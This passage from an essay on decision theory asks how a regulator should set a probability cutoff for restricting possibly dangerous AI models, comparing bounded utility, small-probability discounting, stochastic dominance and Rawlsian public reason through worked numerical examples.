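A reviewer who does not want to restrict harmless models can still use bounded utility, which has a floor and a ceiling, to change how much the stakes count when no test result can bring the probability of danger below the cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas think a ceiling is perhaps the most natural reason to refuse one of the devil's swaps, since a vastly larger prize is hardly better if the old one was already close to the ceiling.

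### Value and utility

The value of an outcome is how good it is. Its utility is the score we give it when we rank risky options, and the two can differ. Suppose you can save 10 lives for certain or toss a coin to save either 9 or 11. If utility equals the number of lives saved, the options are equally good. If each extra life adds less utility than the one before, saving 10 for certain is better.

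A limit on utility is easier to accept than a limit on value, because you can prefer a sure thing to a gamble without believing that each additional person matters less. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, agrees with the philosopher Bradley Monton that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each would matter as much as those already counted. Someone who limits only utility can accept this and say that the limit describes how far they will gamble to help the orphans.

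But on the philosopher Lara Buchak's rival theory of risk, caution changes the weight given to probabilities, not the utilities. For example, a cautious person might square the probability of winning, so that a 50% chance of a prize worth 10 is worth 2.5 instead of 5. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this doesn't prevent fanaticism, because a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory would therefore have to defend the ceiling as a limit on value, which brings back the problem of Monton's orphans.

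If utility runs from 0 to 1, a probability p of any outcome can change expected utility by at most p. Suppose Pascal's wallet is worth 0.00001 on this scale. He will then refuse any offer that he thinks the mugger has less than a one in 100,000 chance of honoring, however many happy days the mugger promises.

### Why accept a limit?

If utility is capped at 1, no gamble can have infinite expected utility. This rules out games like St Petersburg and the money pump built from them.

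*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post defending bounded utility, presents a related proof by the philosopher Vann McGee. Here is a simpler version. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and offers you a bet on each flip:

| Flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives lost if it lands heads | 1 | 4 | 10 | 22 | … |
| Lives gained if it lands tails | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | … |

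Every bet is favourable, since heads and tails are equally likely and you stand to gain more than you could lose. But if you accept them all, you will be one life down whenever heads appears. If heads first appears on the third flip, for instance, you gain 3 + 6 lives and lose 10. The trick requires the stakes to keep growing, which a ceiling on utility prevents.

Nobody can make infinitely many bets, and McGee grants that we can ignore the problem if our interest is purely practical, but he replies that it would be surprising if being rational depended on having only finitely many choices. A commenter on the post compares the proof to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − ..., which seems to come to plus or minus infinity depending on how we group the terms. Mathematicians conclude only that some sums have no answer, not that there must be a largest number.

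*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) points out that the usual axioms of expected utility theory also imply a limit on utility. One of them, Continuity, says that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then Y is better than some gamble that gives a small enough chance of X and otherwise gives Z. If X is a St Petersburg game with no limit on utility, there is no such gamble, because even the tiniest chance of X has infinite expected utility. So longtermists who appeal to these axioms to justify maximising expected value can't also say that the stakes have no upper limit.

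Beckstead and Thomas add a case about our distant descendants, who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can either build a utopia or spend the same resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Without a limit on utility, they would probably keep looking and never build the utopia.

### A worked example

The function and figures below are an original illustration. Let N be the number of lives that people will live from now on, including those already under way, and let

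u(N) = 1 − exp(−N/k)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Extinction scores 0, and the score rises towards 1 without reaching it. The constant k determines how quickly it rises, and here it is 10^10 lives. As before, a false positive costs 1,000 lives, a dangerous model would certainly end humanity, and restriction removes the whole danger.

Suppose first that survival means only the present 8 × 10^9 people. Then u = 1 − exp(−0.8), so a catastrophe lowers utility by about 0.55. Losing 1,000 lives lowers it by (1,000/k) × exp(−0.8), or about 4.5 × 10^-8. Dividing the second loss by the first gives a cutoff of about 8 × 10^-8, or one in 12 million. The cutoff without a limit was one in eight million, so the limit makes the reviewer slightly stricter.

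With more lives at stake, the difference becomes enormous:

| Lives if humanity survives | Cutoff without a limit | Cutoff with k = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^-7 | 8.2 × 10^-8 |
| 3.8 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^-8 | 2.3 × 10^-9 |
| 10^11 | 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^-12 |
| 10^12 | 10^-9 | 3.7 × 10^-51 |
| 10^16 | 10^-13 | About 10^-434,301 |

In the last row, the world is so close to the ceiling that gaining or losing 1,000 lives barely changes its score. Extinction would still take that score from almost 1 to 0. The reviewer would therefore sacrifice the 1,000 patients to avoid an extinction risk far smaller than one in ten trillion.

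The same result holds for any utility function that rises more and more slowly, not just the exponential. The last 1,000 lives add less utility than an average 1,000 lives, so losing all N lives is more than N/1,000 times as bad as losing the last 1,000. This pushes the cutoff below 1,000/N, the figure without a limit.

Tarsney makes the same point without the formula. A bounded maximiser who thinks extinction unlikely, and who expects a very good future if we avoid it, will tend to prefer even a tiny cut in the risk to a sure benefit such as saving a life, because the benefit would almost certainly go to a world already close to the limit, where it would add little utility. A limit does prevent a tiny chance of something wonderful from outweighing a large sure gain, but capability thresholds usually involve a small change in the probability of losing a future that we already expect to have.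 Tarsney proves that no rule can avoid every trade of a sure benefit for a small cut in that kind of risk without ranking some options in a circle or treating some outcomes as impossible to improve.

### How sure is the good future?

The figure of 10^-434,301 assumes that a future of 10^16 lives is certain if humanity survives this model. Suppose instead that the reviewer gives it some probability and thinks that otherwise there will be only the 8 × 10^9 lives already under way:

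| Chance of 10^16 lives if humanity survives | Cutoff without a limit | Cutoff with k = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^-11 | 8.0 × 10^-8 |
| 50% | 2 × 10^-13 | 2.9 × 10^-8 |
| 99% | 1.0 × 10^-13 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| 100% | 10^-13 | About 10^-434,301 |

As its defenders intend, a limit on utility stops an unlikely vast future from dominating the cutoff. A 1% chance of 10^16 lives barely changes the cutoff, and a 1% chance of 10^52 lives would have the same effect. The bounded rule becomes stricter than 10^-13 only if the reviewer is more than 99.9997% sure of the vast future, which nobody should be, given how little anyone knows about the next billion years.

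But the bounded reviewer still depends on an unlikely outcome. In the 99% row, nearly all the weight of the 1,000 deaths comes from the 1% chance that the future will be short. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was just as good, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible history. The utopians can give everyone alive a modest benefit if the past was good, or give a few people a similar benefit if the conspiracy theory is true. With bounded utility, helping the few might be better, because benefits add much more utility to a world that isn't near the upper limit.

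### Counting only what a decision changes

We could instead apply the function to the number of lives lost because of a decision, compared with what would otherwise have happened. The badness of losing x lives is then 1 − exp(−x/k). Losing 1,000 lives always scores 10^-7, and no catastrophe can score more than 1, so the cutoff never falls below one in ten million, whether the future holds 10^16 lives or 10^52. Most people who reject a cutoff of 10^-13 probably have this approach in mind.

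Limiting utility produces a strange attitude to very large losses. Losing 10^11 lives scores 0.99995, while a 99% chance of losing 10^16 scores 0.99. The reviewer would therefore accept a 99% risk of losing 10^16 lives to avoid losing a hundred-thousandth as many for certain. Any floor on utility leads to similar gambles, because further losses barely lower utility near the floor. Scoring changes in the number of lives, rather than totals, can also rank one policy below another when both give the same chance of every total, which conflicts with stochastic dominance.

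### Too cautious near the ceiling

A bounded maximiser takes too few risks when outcomes are close to the limit on utility. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss in which heads gives you 10^10 years of happy life and tails gives you an hour of misery. You can raise the prize to 10^80 years by adding one second to the misery. A bounded maximiser should refuse this trade if the utility of 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit.

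They also describe a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can make it save ten times as many, but the new part fails one time in a hundred, in which case the machine saves 999. Each further improvement multiplies the main prize by ten but saves one fewer person if the part fails. If k is 10^10 in the function above and lives saved are counted from zero, the first nine improvements are worth making. The tenth would raise the main prize from one trillion lives to ten trillion, but you would have to turn it down because of a 0.1% chance of saving 990 people instead of 991.

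Defenders of a limit can reply that they never agreed that ten trillion lives was a much better prize to gamble for than one trillion. This reply is consistent, but it requires them to accept the conclusion that Beckstead and Thomas find implausible.

Kosonen raises a different problem. If every life adds the same value and utility has a limit, the theory sometimes recommends an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose a disaster threatens all 8 × 10^9 people. One plan will certainly save half of them, chosen at random, so everyone has a 50% chance of survival. Another plan has a 59% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. With k at 10^10, the first plan scores 0.330 and the second 0.325, so the theory recommends the first, even though it gives everyone a lower chance of survival.

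This is less damaging than it sounds, because the first plan guarantees that humanity survives and the second has a 41% chance of ending it. Many people would accept a somewhat lower chance of living to avoid that risk, and Tarsney's preference for the starship that protects against an empty universe rests on the same concern. But anyone who gives this reply must admit that the limit reflects a concern for humanity as a whole, beyond the interests of its members.

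### Do distant and past lives matter?

If utility has a limit and depends on the total value of the world, how much good we can do may depend on what has already happened elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could not become trivial just because life went very well in remote galaxies long ago.

A ranking can even reverse. Baker uses an S-shaped function, tanh, which has both a floor and a ceiling. Let utility be tanh(V/10^10), where V is the number of good lives in the world minus the number of bad ones. You can save 5 × 10^8 lives for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 10^10. The table shows how much each option adds to expected utility:

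| Good lives minus bad lives before you act | Sure option | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.076 | Gamble |
| 3 × 10^10 | 0.00047 | 0.00043 | Sure option |

Historians could therefore change your decision by discovering that people in the past were happier than we thought. The exponential function in the worked example avoids this reversal, because a fixed number of past lives shrinks both sides of the comparison by the same factor. But the function has no lower bound for outcomes worse than extinction, so it doesn't protect against a mugger who threatens to torture people.

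One defence of bounded utility is that it makes sense to care more about improving a world that has gone badly. Another is that unbounded theories face this problem too, since Russell showed that if we accept stochastic dominance, we can't always leave distant events out of the comparison. Russell also describes a model that adds a bounded score for what happens nearby to a bounded score for what happens far away, so that distant events never affect which nearby option is better. But in this model no distant improvement, however vast, can make up for a large enough loss nearby, and someone has to decide where "nearby" ends.

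### Who chooses k?

Nothing in the case for a limit says where it should be. The next table varies k in the worked example. In the last column, the function applies only to the lives that a decision costs:

| k | Cutoff, 8 × 10^9 lives at stake | Cutoff, 10^16 lives at stake | Cutoff, 10^16 lives at stake, counting only changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 3.4 × 10^-10 | About 10^-4,342,951 | 10^-6 |
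| 10^10 | 8.2 × 10^-8 | About 10^-434,301 | 10^-7 |
| 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^-7 | About 10^-43,437 | 10^-8 |
| 10^20 | 1.25 × 10^-7 | 10^-13 | 10^-13 |

With only the present population at stake, raising k tenfold from 10^10 makes the cutoff about one and a half times higher, and lowering k tenfold makes it about 240 times lower. With 10^16 lives at stake, the same adjustments to k move the cutoff by hundreds of thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. When we count only changes, the lowest possible cutoff is 1,000/k, so a regulator who picks k because it gives a sensible cutoff is in effect picking the cutoff directly.

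A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a limit low enough to affect real decisions looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while a very high one is no different in practice from having no limit. The author replies that the limit is well above, but not wildly above, what they hope humanity will achieve, and that the idea is meant to clarify their values, not to guide everyday decisions. They accept a limit mainly because, when they imagine better and better utopias, each improvement seems smaller than the last. They acknowledge that others may not have the same reaction.

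Tarsney answers that no single value of k is rationally required. People may reasonably differ in how much risk they will take, and any bounded function is permissible if it always gives better outcomes higher scores. This is a good defence for someone deciding how to spend their own money, but it gives a regulator no reason to use one k when citizens would choose others.

The choice matters much less if restricting a safe model might itself cause humanity to lose its future. With the earlier figures for that risk, k = 10^10 gives a cutoff of about one in 100,000 for both 8 × 10^9 and 10^16 lives, nearly identical to the cutoff without a limit.

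### What if you are unsure whether utility has a limit?

Someone who finds these arguments evenly balanced might give some credence to each view. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can bring fanaticism back. Suppose that you and every theory you take seriously rank options by expected utility, and that your ranking matches the theories' rankings whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, so it has no limit if any one of theirs has none.

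For example, a reviewer might be 99% confident in the bounded rule that counts only changes and 1% confident that utility has no limit. If the two views agree about how bad small losses are, losing 10^16 lives scores

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10^16/10^10 ≈ 10,000

while losing 1,000 still scores 10^-7. The cutoff falls from 10^-7 to 10^-11, and with 10^52 lives at stake it falls to 10^-47. (For the rule that counts the total number of lives, the same 1% of doubt raises the absurd cutoff of 10^-434,301 to about 10^-13, because the unbounded view is the only one on which the patients still matter.) Philosophers disagree about whether we can compare the scales of different moral theories at all, so the exact figures depend on that assumption of agreement.

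Baker considers applying the limit after combining the theories. In his example, you are 99.999% confident in a moderate theory that scores the first option 10 and the second 5. You give the remaining 0.001% to a fanatical theory that scores them 5 and 1,000,000. The second option wins on the plain average, by about 15 to 10. If you pass every score through a function with a ceiling of 100 before averaging, the first option wins by 9.97 to 5.

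The ceiling can also hide differences that ought to matter. Suppose you have 49% credence in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 51% in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. Both differences become about 100 under the ceiling, so you follow the slightly more likely theory, even though ten times as much is at stake on the other theory. Baker also argues that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether to apply the ceiling and how high to set it. If they also average over that uncertainty, the view without a ceiling can dominate again.

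We can't avoid the problem by ruling out every theory with very high stakes. Baker thinks we may know that a mugger in the street has no magical powers, but that we don't know that longtermism is false.

Other philosophers reject the averaging. Under My Favourite Theory, you act on whichever theory you find most likely and ignore the rest. The reviewer could then use a cutoff of 10^-7 while 51% confident in the limit, but would have to switch to 10^-13 if their confidence fell to 49%. Externalists hold that there are no special rules for acting under moral uncertainty. On their view, if a limit is correct, the reviewer's doubts about it don't change the cutoff they ought to use. The reviewer still has to work out whether the limit is correct.

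## Can a decision-maker ignore very small probabilities?

A reviewer could stop counting outcomes once they are improbable enough, instead of limiting how much an outcome can count. Tarsney traces this idea, called small-probability discounting, to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended it more recently. It fits the way most of us live, since hardly anyone stays indoors for fear of meteorites, and it would let the reviewer ignore a one-in-ten-trillion risk. But it is hard to state the rule so that it doesn't also exclude risks we ought to take seriously.

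### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Suppose a reviewer treats any outcome with a probability below one in 1,000 as impossible. A model has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that kills between 5,001 and 6,000 people, with each number equally likely. Each exact death toll then has a probability of one in 10,000, so the reviewer ignores all 1,000 of them and considers the model harmless. If a second model has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that kills exactly 100 people, the reviewer will count those deaths and prefer to release the first model, even though the attack it might enable would kill more than 5,000.

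Applying the limit to states of the world instead of outcomes doesn't help much. If there is a one-in-500 chance that a model can design a new pathogen, the reviewer counts that risk. But the reviewer could also divide this possibility into seven states, according to the day of the week on which someone first tries it. Each state has a probability of only one in 3,500, so the reviewer ignores all seven. If the states are described in enough detail, every state, including the actual one, falls below the limit.

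A more careful reviewer might start with the least likely outcome and keep ignoring outcomes until their combined probability reaches 1%. Suppose a model has a 0.6% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills exactly ten people. The reviewer ignores extinction and counts only the accident. Now suppose the accident is equally likely to kill any number of people from six to fifteen. Each death toll has a probability of 0.1%, so the reviewer ignores all ten first. Their combined probability is 1%, so the reviewer now counts extinction. Whether extinction counts therefore depends on how precisely someone described the accident.

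Yoaav Isaacs and other philosophers object that discounting violates dominance. The reviewer who prefers the model that could kill 6,000 is one example, because the other model is at least as likely to keep deaths below any given number. In a simpler case, two safety plans cost the same and work equally well, except that one would also save a million people in a situation that has a one-in-a-billion chance of arising. Someone who ignores that situation has no reason to choose the better plan. A defender of discounting can use ignored situations to break ties. This gives the right answer about the plans but not about the two models, because the reviewer doesn't see them as tied.

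Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a different reason for treating some tiny probabilities as zero, which is that our evidence is usually too coarse for us to assign a very improbable outcome any definite probability. Rounding down can then be a judgement about the evidence instead of a rule about how to choose. This argument fits a reviewer whose tests can't distinguish a risk of 10^-13 from one of 10^-15. But tests that coarse may not distinguish 10^-13 from 10^-9 either, so the reviewer also needs a reason to round down rather than up.

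### Trimming the best and worst cases

Tail discounting avoids the problem of how to divide up outcomes. The reviewer ranks everything that could happen under an option from worst to best, then discounts the extremes at each end, say the worst and best 0.01%. One way is to treat everything in the worst 0.01% as if it were only as bad as the outcome at the edge of that range, and likewise for the best 0.01%. In the attack example, a toll of 6,000 might count as 5,999, while all the other tolls would stay the same. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule can also respect stochastic dominance if the trimmed parts are used as tiebreakers.

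Suppose a model adds a one-in-ten-trillion chance of extinction and nothing else threatens humanity. Extinction then lies entirely within the worst 0.01%, so the reviewer ignores it and releases the model.

Now suppose other threats already carry a 5% risk of extinction. When the reviewer lines up the outcomes, the worst 5% are all extinction, including the outcome at the edge of the trimmed part, so trimming changes nothing. Releasing the model raises the risk of extinction from 5% to 5% plus one in ten trillion. This increase falls well outside the trimmed part, so the reviewer counts it in full. With 10^16 lives at stake, the cutoff is again 10^-13.

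The background risk is probably high enough for this to matter. In his 2026 book, Tarsney cites a survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 6%. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 1%. Even the lower figure is 100 times the trimmed 0.01%. A reviewer could trim the worst 6% instead, but would then be ignoring a roughly one-in-seventeen risk of extinction.

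Tail discounting also leads to money pumps, as Kosonen has argued. In a simple one, you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 0.02% chance of saving 100 million. You trim the best 0.01%, but the outcome at the cutoff is still a win, so the prize counts in full. You therefore value the gamble at 20,000 lives and choose it.

But suppose you will face this choice only if a fair coin lands heads. Before the toss, the gamble gives you just a 0.01% chance of winning, and you trim all of it. You would now rather save the 1,000, but you can foresee that you will gamble if the coin lands heads. You would therefore give up one life to have someone remove the gamble in advance, even though you could save the 1,000 without giving up that life by choosing them after the coin lands heads.

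### Comparing options percentile by percentile

Tarsney describes a rule, quantile discounting, that ignores small changes in probability wherever they fall. The reviewer lines up the outcomes of both options from worst to best and compares them at each point. If one option is better over only a tiny range of probability, say less than 0.01%, and the other is better over a much larger range, the reviewer chooses the other, no matter how much better the first is within its tiny range.

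With a 5% risk from other threats and 1,000 patients whom a safe model would save, the comparison looks like this:

| Part of the line, from worst to best | Release the model | Restrict it | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | Extinction | Extinction | Neither |
| Next one in ten trillion | Extinction | Humanity survives, but 1,000 patients die | Restrict |
| Remaining 95% or so | Humanity survives and so do the patients | Humanity survives, but 1,000 patients die | Release |

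The reviewer releases the model whether the future holds 10^16 lives or 10^52. Most people who object to a cutoff of 10^-13 want this answer, and no background risk can change it. But to save the same 1,000 patients, the reviewer would also release a model that added a one-in-20,000 chance of extinction, which amounts to 400,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Lowering the 0.01% limit far enough would prevent that, but any limit leads to a more basic problem.

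### Going round in a circle

Quantile discounting is the kind of rule that, by Tarsney's proof, must rank some options in a circle. A limit of 0.01% would produce a circle of 10,000 steps, so for a shorter example, suppose someone treats even a 25% shift as small. There are four equally likely states of the world, and the table shows how many thousands of lives each option saves:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
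|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each move down the table saves 1,000 more people in three of the four states and 3,000 fewer in the other. For example, moving from B to C improves every state except State 2, which gets worse. Someone who ignores 25% shifts therefore prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D, which is a cycle.

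If each move took away 5,000 lives instead of 4,000, the same person would end up saving 3,000 people in every state instead of 4,000. They would have made four choices that each seemed an improvement but together lost 1,000 lives for certain.

The proof assumes only that any outcome could be at least slightly better or worse, that we should prefer a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain, and that preferences should not form a circle. Tarsney thinks the last assumption is the easiest to give up, but still considers giving it up a serious drawback. Tail discounting and bounded utility avoid the circle only because someone who follows them will at some point prefer the small shift in probability.

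This argument gives a regulator a good practical reason not to ignore a 1% risk, but only a theoretical reason not to ignore a risk of 10^-13. If each release saves 1,000 lives and carries a 10^-13 chance of losing 10^16 lives, the regulator would have to make ten trillion decisions to complete the circle, which would take more than 300,000 years at one decision a second. Someone who ignores shifts of 1% could complete a circle in 100 steps, and a large agency could realistically make that many decisions.

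Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, is less troubled by such arguments. He holds that some arguments for fanaticism succeed only against the less plausible moderate views, while others raise problems that fanatics also face. He compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works for everyday objects but fails at extreme speeds and sizes. The comparison is fair, but physicists have relativity and quantum mechanics for the extreme cases, while a reviewer considering a risk of 10^-13 has no agreed replacement for expected value.

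### Leaving some preferences open

Tarsney's own answer is permissivism, the view that rationality requires us neither to be fanatics nor to reject every fanatical trade. On this view, we may maximise a bounded utility function. We may also have incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options we neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good.

Someone with incomplete preferences can avoid the circle by sticking to what their earlier choices imply. They might have no preference between A and B and choose B, then choose C over B and D over C. These choices rank D above A, so they must refuse the last trade, of D for A. Until then, they can act like someone who ignores small probabilities.

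In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney rules out both always giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of something vast and always refusing to. The first policy fails because of the money pump, in which the fanatic ends up saving half as many people as they could have, and the second fails because of the circle.

This position is sensible for one person but awkward for a regulator. An agency that has already allowed the release of several models might have to restrict the next one to stay consistent, even though the evidence about all of them is the same. The developer of that model would object that it was restricted only because it came later.

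Permissivism also gives little guidance about any particular risk. Tarsney acknowledges this worry and answers in part that we have much less freedom in practice than the theory suggests.

### How ignorance about the rest of the world helps expected value

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) begins with a gamble that has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of costing one. On its own, the gamble doesn't stochastically dominate doing nothing, since doing nothing is more likely to avoid a loss. But suppose you care about the total number of good lives in the world, including those of people long dead or far away. Nothing you do will affect most of that total, and you don't know how large it is. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty.

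If each whole number close to a given total has a 0.1% chance of being the true number of lives before you act, the gamble makes the world more likely to reach that total. It lifts the world to the total if you win and the world was one or two lives short, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2%, or 0.1%. It drops the world below the total if you lose and the world had exactly that number of lives, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1%, or 0.05%. If the same holds for every total, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

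The argument holds if the probabilities never change by more than a factor of two over a span of three lives. This requires your uncertainty to be spread widely enough, and the probabilities of extreme totals to fall no faster than exponentially. An ordinary bell curve falls faster than that, so the argument fails for someone whose uncertainty has that shape. The background must also be independent of your choice and of whether the gamble succeeds.

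Fairly little uncertainty about the background is enough for stochastic dominance to decide everyday gambles. In one of Tarsney's illustrations, you are 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of your best guess. By his theorem, a coin toss that would either save 12 people or lose 10 then dominates doing nothing. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must take the gamble, however cautious they are, much as someone who maximises expected value would.

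Long shots are different. Compare saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of an enormous prize:

- The long shot can raise the chance of reaching any total by at most its own probability of success, however large the prize is.
- Saving one life raises the chance of reaching a typical total by about one divided by the spread of the background, because that is roughly the chance that the world was exactly one life short.

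If the probability of the prize is lower than that, saving one life gives the better chance of reaching a typical total, and the long shot can't dominate. The probability at which dominance stops is therefore roughly

sure gain / spread of the background

*Exceeding Expectations* measures the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the spread is a million lives, a one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion lives dominates saving one person. A one-in-ten-million chance doesn't, even if the outcome is 10^52 lives. When the probability is below the limit, stochastic dominance permits either choice.

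### What should you do with $3,500?

In his book, Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, that is about what it costs to save a life by giving vitamin A to children in poor countries. The donor could instead spend the money on reducing extinction risk.

The limit depends on how uncertain we are about the rest of the world. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about past human lives alone gives a spread of billions of lives. He then adds other animals and assumes an average vertebrate counts for at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human. If 10^18 vertebrates have lived on Earth, which is probably a large underestimate, and we can't tell whether their lives were good or bad on the whole, the spread is about 10^14 human lives. The limit for a donor who could save one life is then about 10^-14.

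Tarsney's cautious estimate of what the donor could achieve uses the same $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes that Thorstad examined. He starts with the superforecasters' 1% risk of extinction, attributes a tenth of it to biotechnology, and assumes that the programme would remove a hundredth of that tenth. The whole programme then lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. A more optimistic published estimate is that $100 billion could lower the risk by a full percentage point. If every dollar does equal good, the donor's share works out as follows:

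| | Cautious estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that $3,500 prevents extinction | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 3.5 × 10^-10 |
| Chance that it also leads to a vast future, if one in 100 surviving civilisations has one | 1.4 × 10^-15 | 3.5 × 10^-12 |
| Compared with a limit of 10^-14 | Below: the donor may choose either | Above: the donor must choose extinction risk |

Expected value alone would clearly favor protecting the future over providing vitamin A. If a vast future means 10^17 lives, even the cautious estimate is that $3,500 spent on protecting it would save 140 lives in expectation, compared with one life if spent on vitamin A.

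Tarsney expects a careful analysis to favor reducing extinction risk. A donor who gives the optimistic estimate just a 1% chance of being right has a 3.5 × 10^-14 chance of making the difference, which is above the limit. But this conclusion depends on counting animals. If we count only humans and take the spread to be a billion lives, the limit rises to 10^-9, and even the optimistic estimate is far below it.

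Tarsney also gives a case in which we are probably free to ignore a small probability. At any moment, you might be carrying a new pathogen that will wipe out humanity if you pass it on. With enough future lives at stake, someone who maximises expected value might have to wear full protective equipment to work every day. But the chance that this would prevent extinction is so small compared with the sacrifice that it probably falls below the limit, so stochastic dominance doesn't require wearing the equipment.

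### Who has to accept this result?

Tarsney assumes that value is impartial and additive, so the value of the world is the sum of the value of every life, whenever and wherever it is lived. Longtermists who arrive at 10^16 by adding up lives can hardly object, since their sum relies on the same assumption. But a regulator might think that their job is to protect the public, and that the happiness of fish in the Cretaceous is irrelevant to that job. The background then shrinks to things like the future welfare of citizens, and the limit rises.

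Even on Tarsney's assumption, the result is strange. If biologists learned a great deal about how prehistoric animals felt, the spread would shrink and we would be free to ignore some risks that we must now act on. Critics of bounded utility complained that what happened long ago could change which option is better, and here our ignorance of what happened can do the same.

The reply is that the donor has said they want the world to contain as much good as possible. If reducing extinction risk gives a better chance of reaching every possible total, it is hard to see why a donor with that aim would choose the alternative. I think this reply succeeds against people who accept impartial additive value, and shows others how much else they would have to accept along with it.

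### What happens to cutoffs of 10^-13 and 10^-5?

The cutoff of 10^-13 came from a case in which restricting a model removes all of its risk, costs 1,000 lives and does nothing to endanger the future. The cutoff of 10^-5 came from a case in which restriction removes only a tenth of the risk and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction itself. With 10^16 lives at stake, each rule gives these cutoffs:

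| Rule | If restriction can't endanger the future | If restriction has a one-in-a-million chance of ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10^-13 | 10^-5 |
| Ignore states less likely than 0.01% | 10^-4 | 10^-4 or 10^-3, depending on how we divide the states |
| Trim the tails by 0.01%, with a 5% risk from other threats | 10^-13 | 10^-5 |
| Quantile discounting at 0.01% | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| Stochastic dominance, spread of 10^14 lives | Must restrict above 10^-11, optional below | 10^-5 |
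| Stochastic dominance, spread of 10^9 lives | Must restrict above 10^-6, optional below | Must restrict above 2 × 10^-5, must release below 10^-5 |

The second row gives two figures, depending on whether the reviewer treats "the model is dangerous" as one state or separates out the tenth of cases in which restriction would help.

A reviewer who accepts stochastic dominance and nothing stronger may reject the cutoff of 10^-13. The reviewer may either restrict or release a model that carries a one-in-ten-trillion risk, even if the future holds 10^52 lives. Restriction becomes compulsory at that level of risk only if the spread is at least 10^16 lives, since 1,000 divided by 10^16 is 10^-13. Someone who thinks that 10^21 vertebrates have lived, and who counts each as one ten-thousandth of a human, would have a spread of 10^17 and would have to restrict the model.

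There is almost no such freedom around 10^-5. Below that level, restricting the model is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it and also leads to 1,000 deaths, so releasing it is better on any reasonable rule. Slightly above that level, restriction lowers the risk of extinction by enough to dominate release. With a spread of 10^14 lives, either choice is permissible only between 10^-5 and about 1.00001 × 10^-5. The inputs are still guesses, but once we have them, attitudes to risk barely affect the answer.

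Rules that ignore any probability below 0.01% reject the cutoff of 10^-13, but they replace it with cutoffs that are far too lax. At 10^-4, a reviewer would accept 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive to save 1,000 patients. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would fix this, since it would raise the cutoff of 10^-13 to 10^-9 and leave the cutoff of 10^-5 almost unchanged. But a limit of one in a million or one in a trillion would also be consistent with everything the defenders of discounting have said. A regulator who chose one in a billion would have to explain to developers and the public why it had not chosen one of those instead.

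## May a government impose a threshold that rests on contested values?

When a regulator explains a cutoff, some people will disagree with the ethical view behind it. A donor can act on whatever view of future people seems right, but a government enforces its view with fines and court orders, so people who reject it still have to obey.

A longtermist who counts 10^16 future lives would restrict the earlier model, which has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity, giving up 1,000 patients to save 10,000 lives in expectation. A citizen who sees no value in bringing new people into existence thinks the restriction saves only 0.008 lives in expectation. They agree about the test results and the arithmetic. If the citizen's mother is one of the patients, it is hard to see how the government could justify the restriction to the citizen.

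### What public reason requires

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of what a government owes such a citizen. He argued that free people will always disagree about religion, morality and what makes a life good, even if nobody is ignorant or selfish. He called the reasons for this the burdens of judgement. Evidence is often complicated and conflicting, and people who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and our life experience affects how we apply them.

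A reasonable citizen, in Rawls's sense, accepts the burdens of judgement and will cooperate with others on fair terms if they do the same, but can still be wrong about many things. Under Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, the use of political power is proper only if it accords with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. On fundamental questions, officials should therefore give public reasons, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy.

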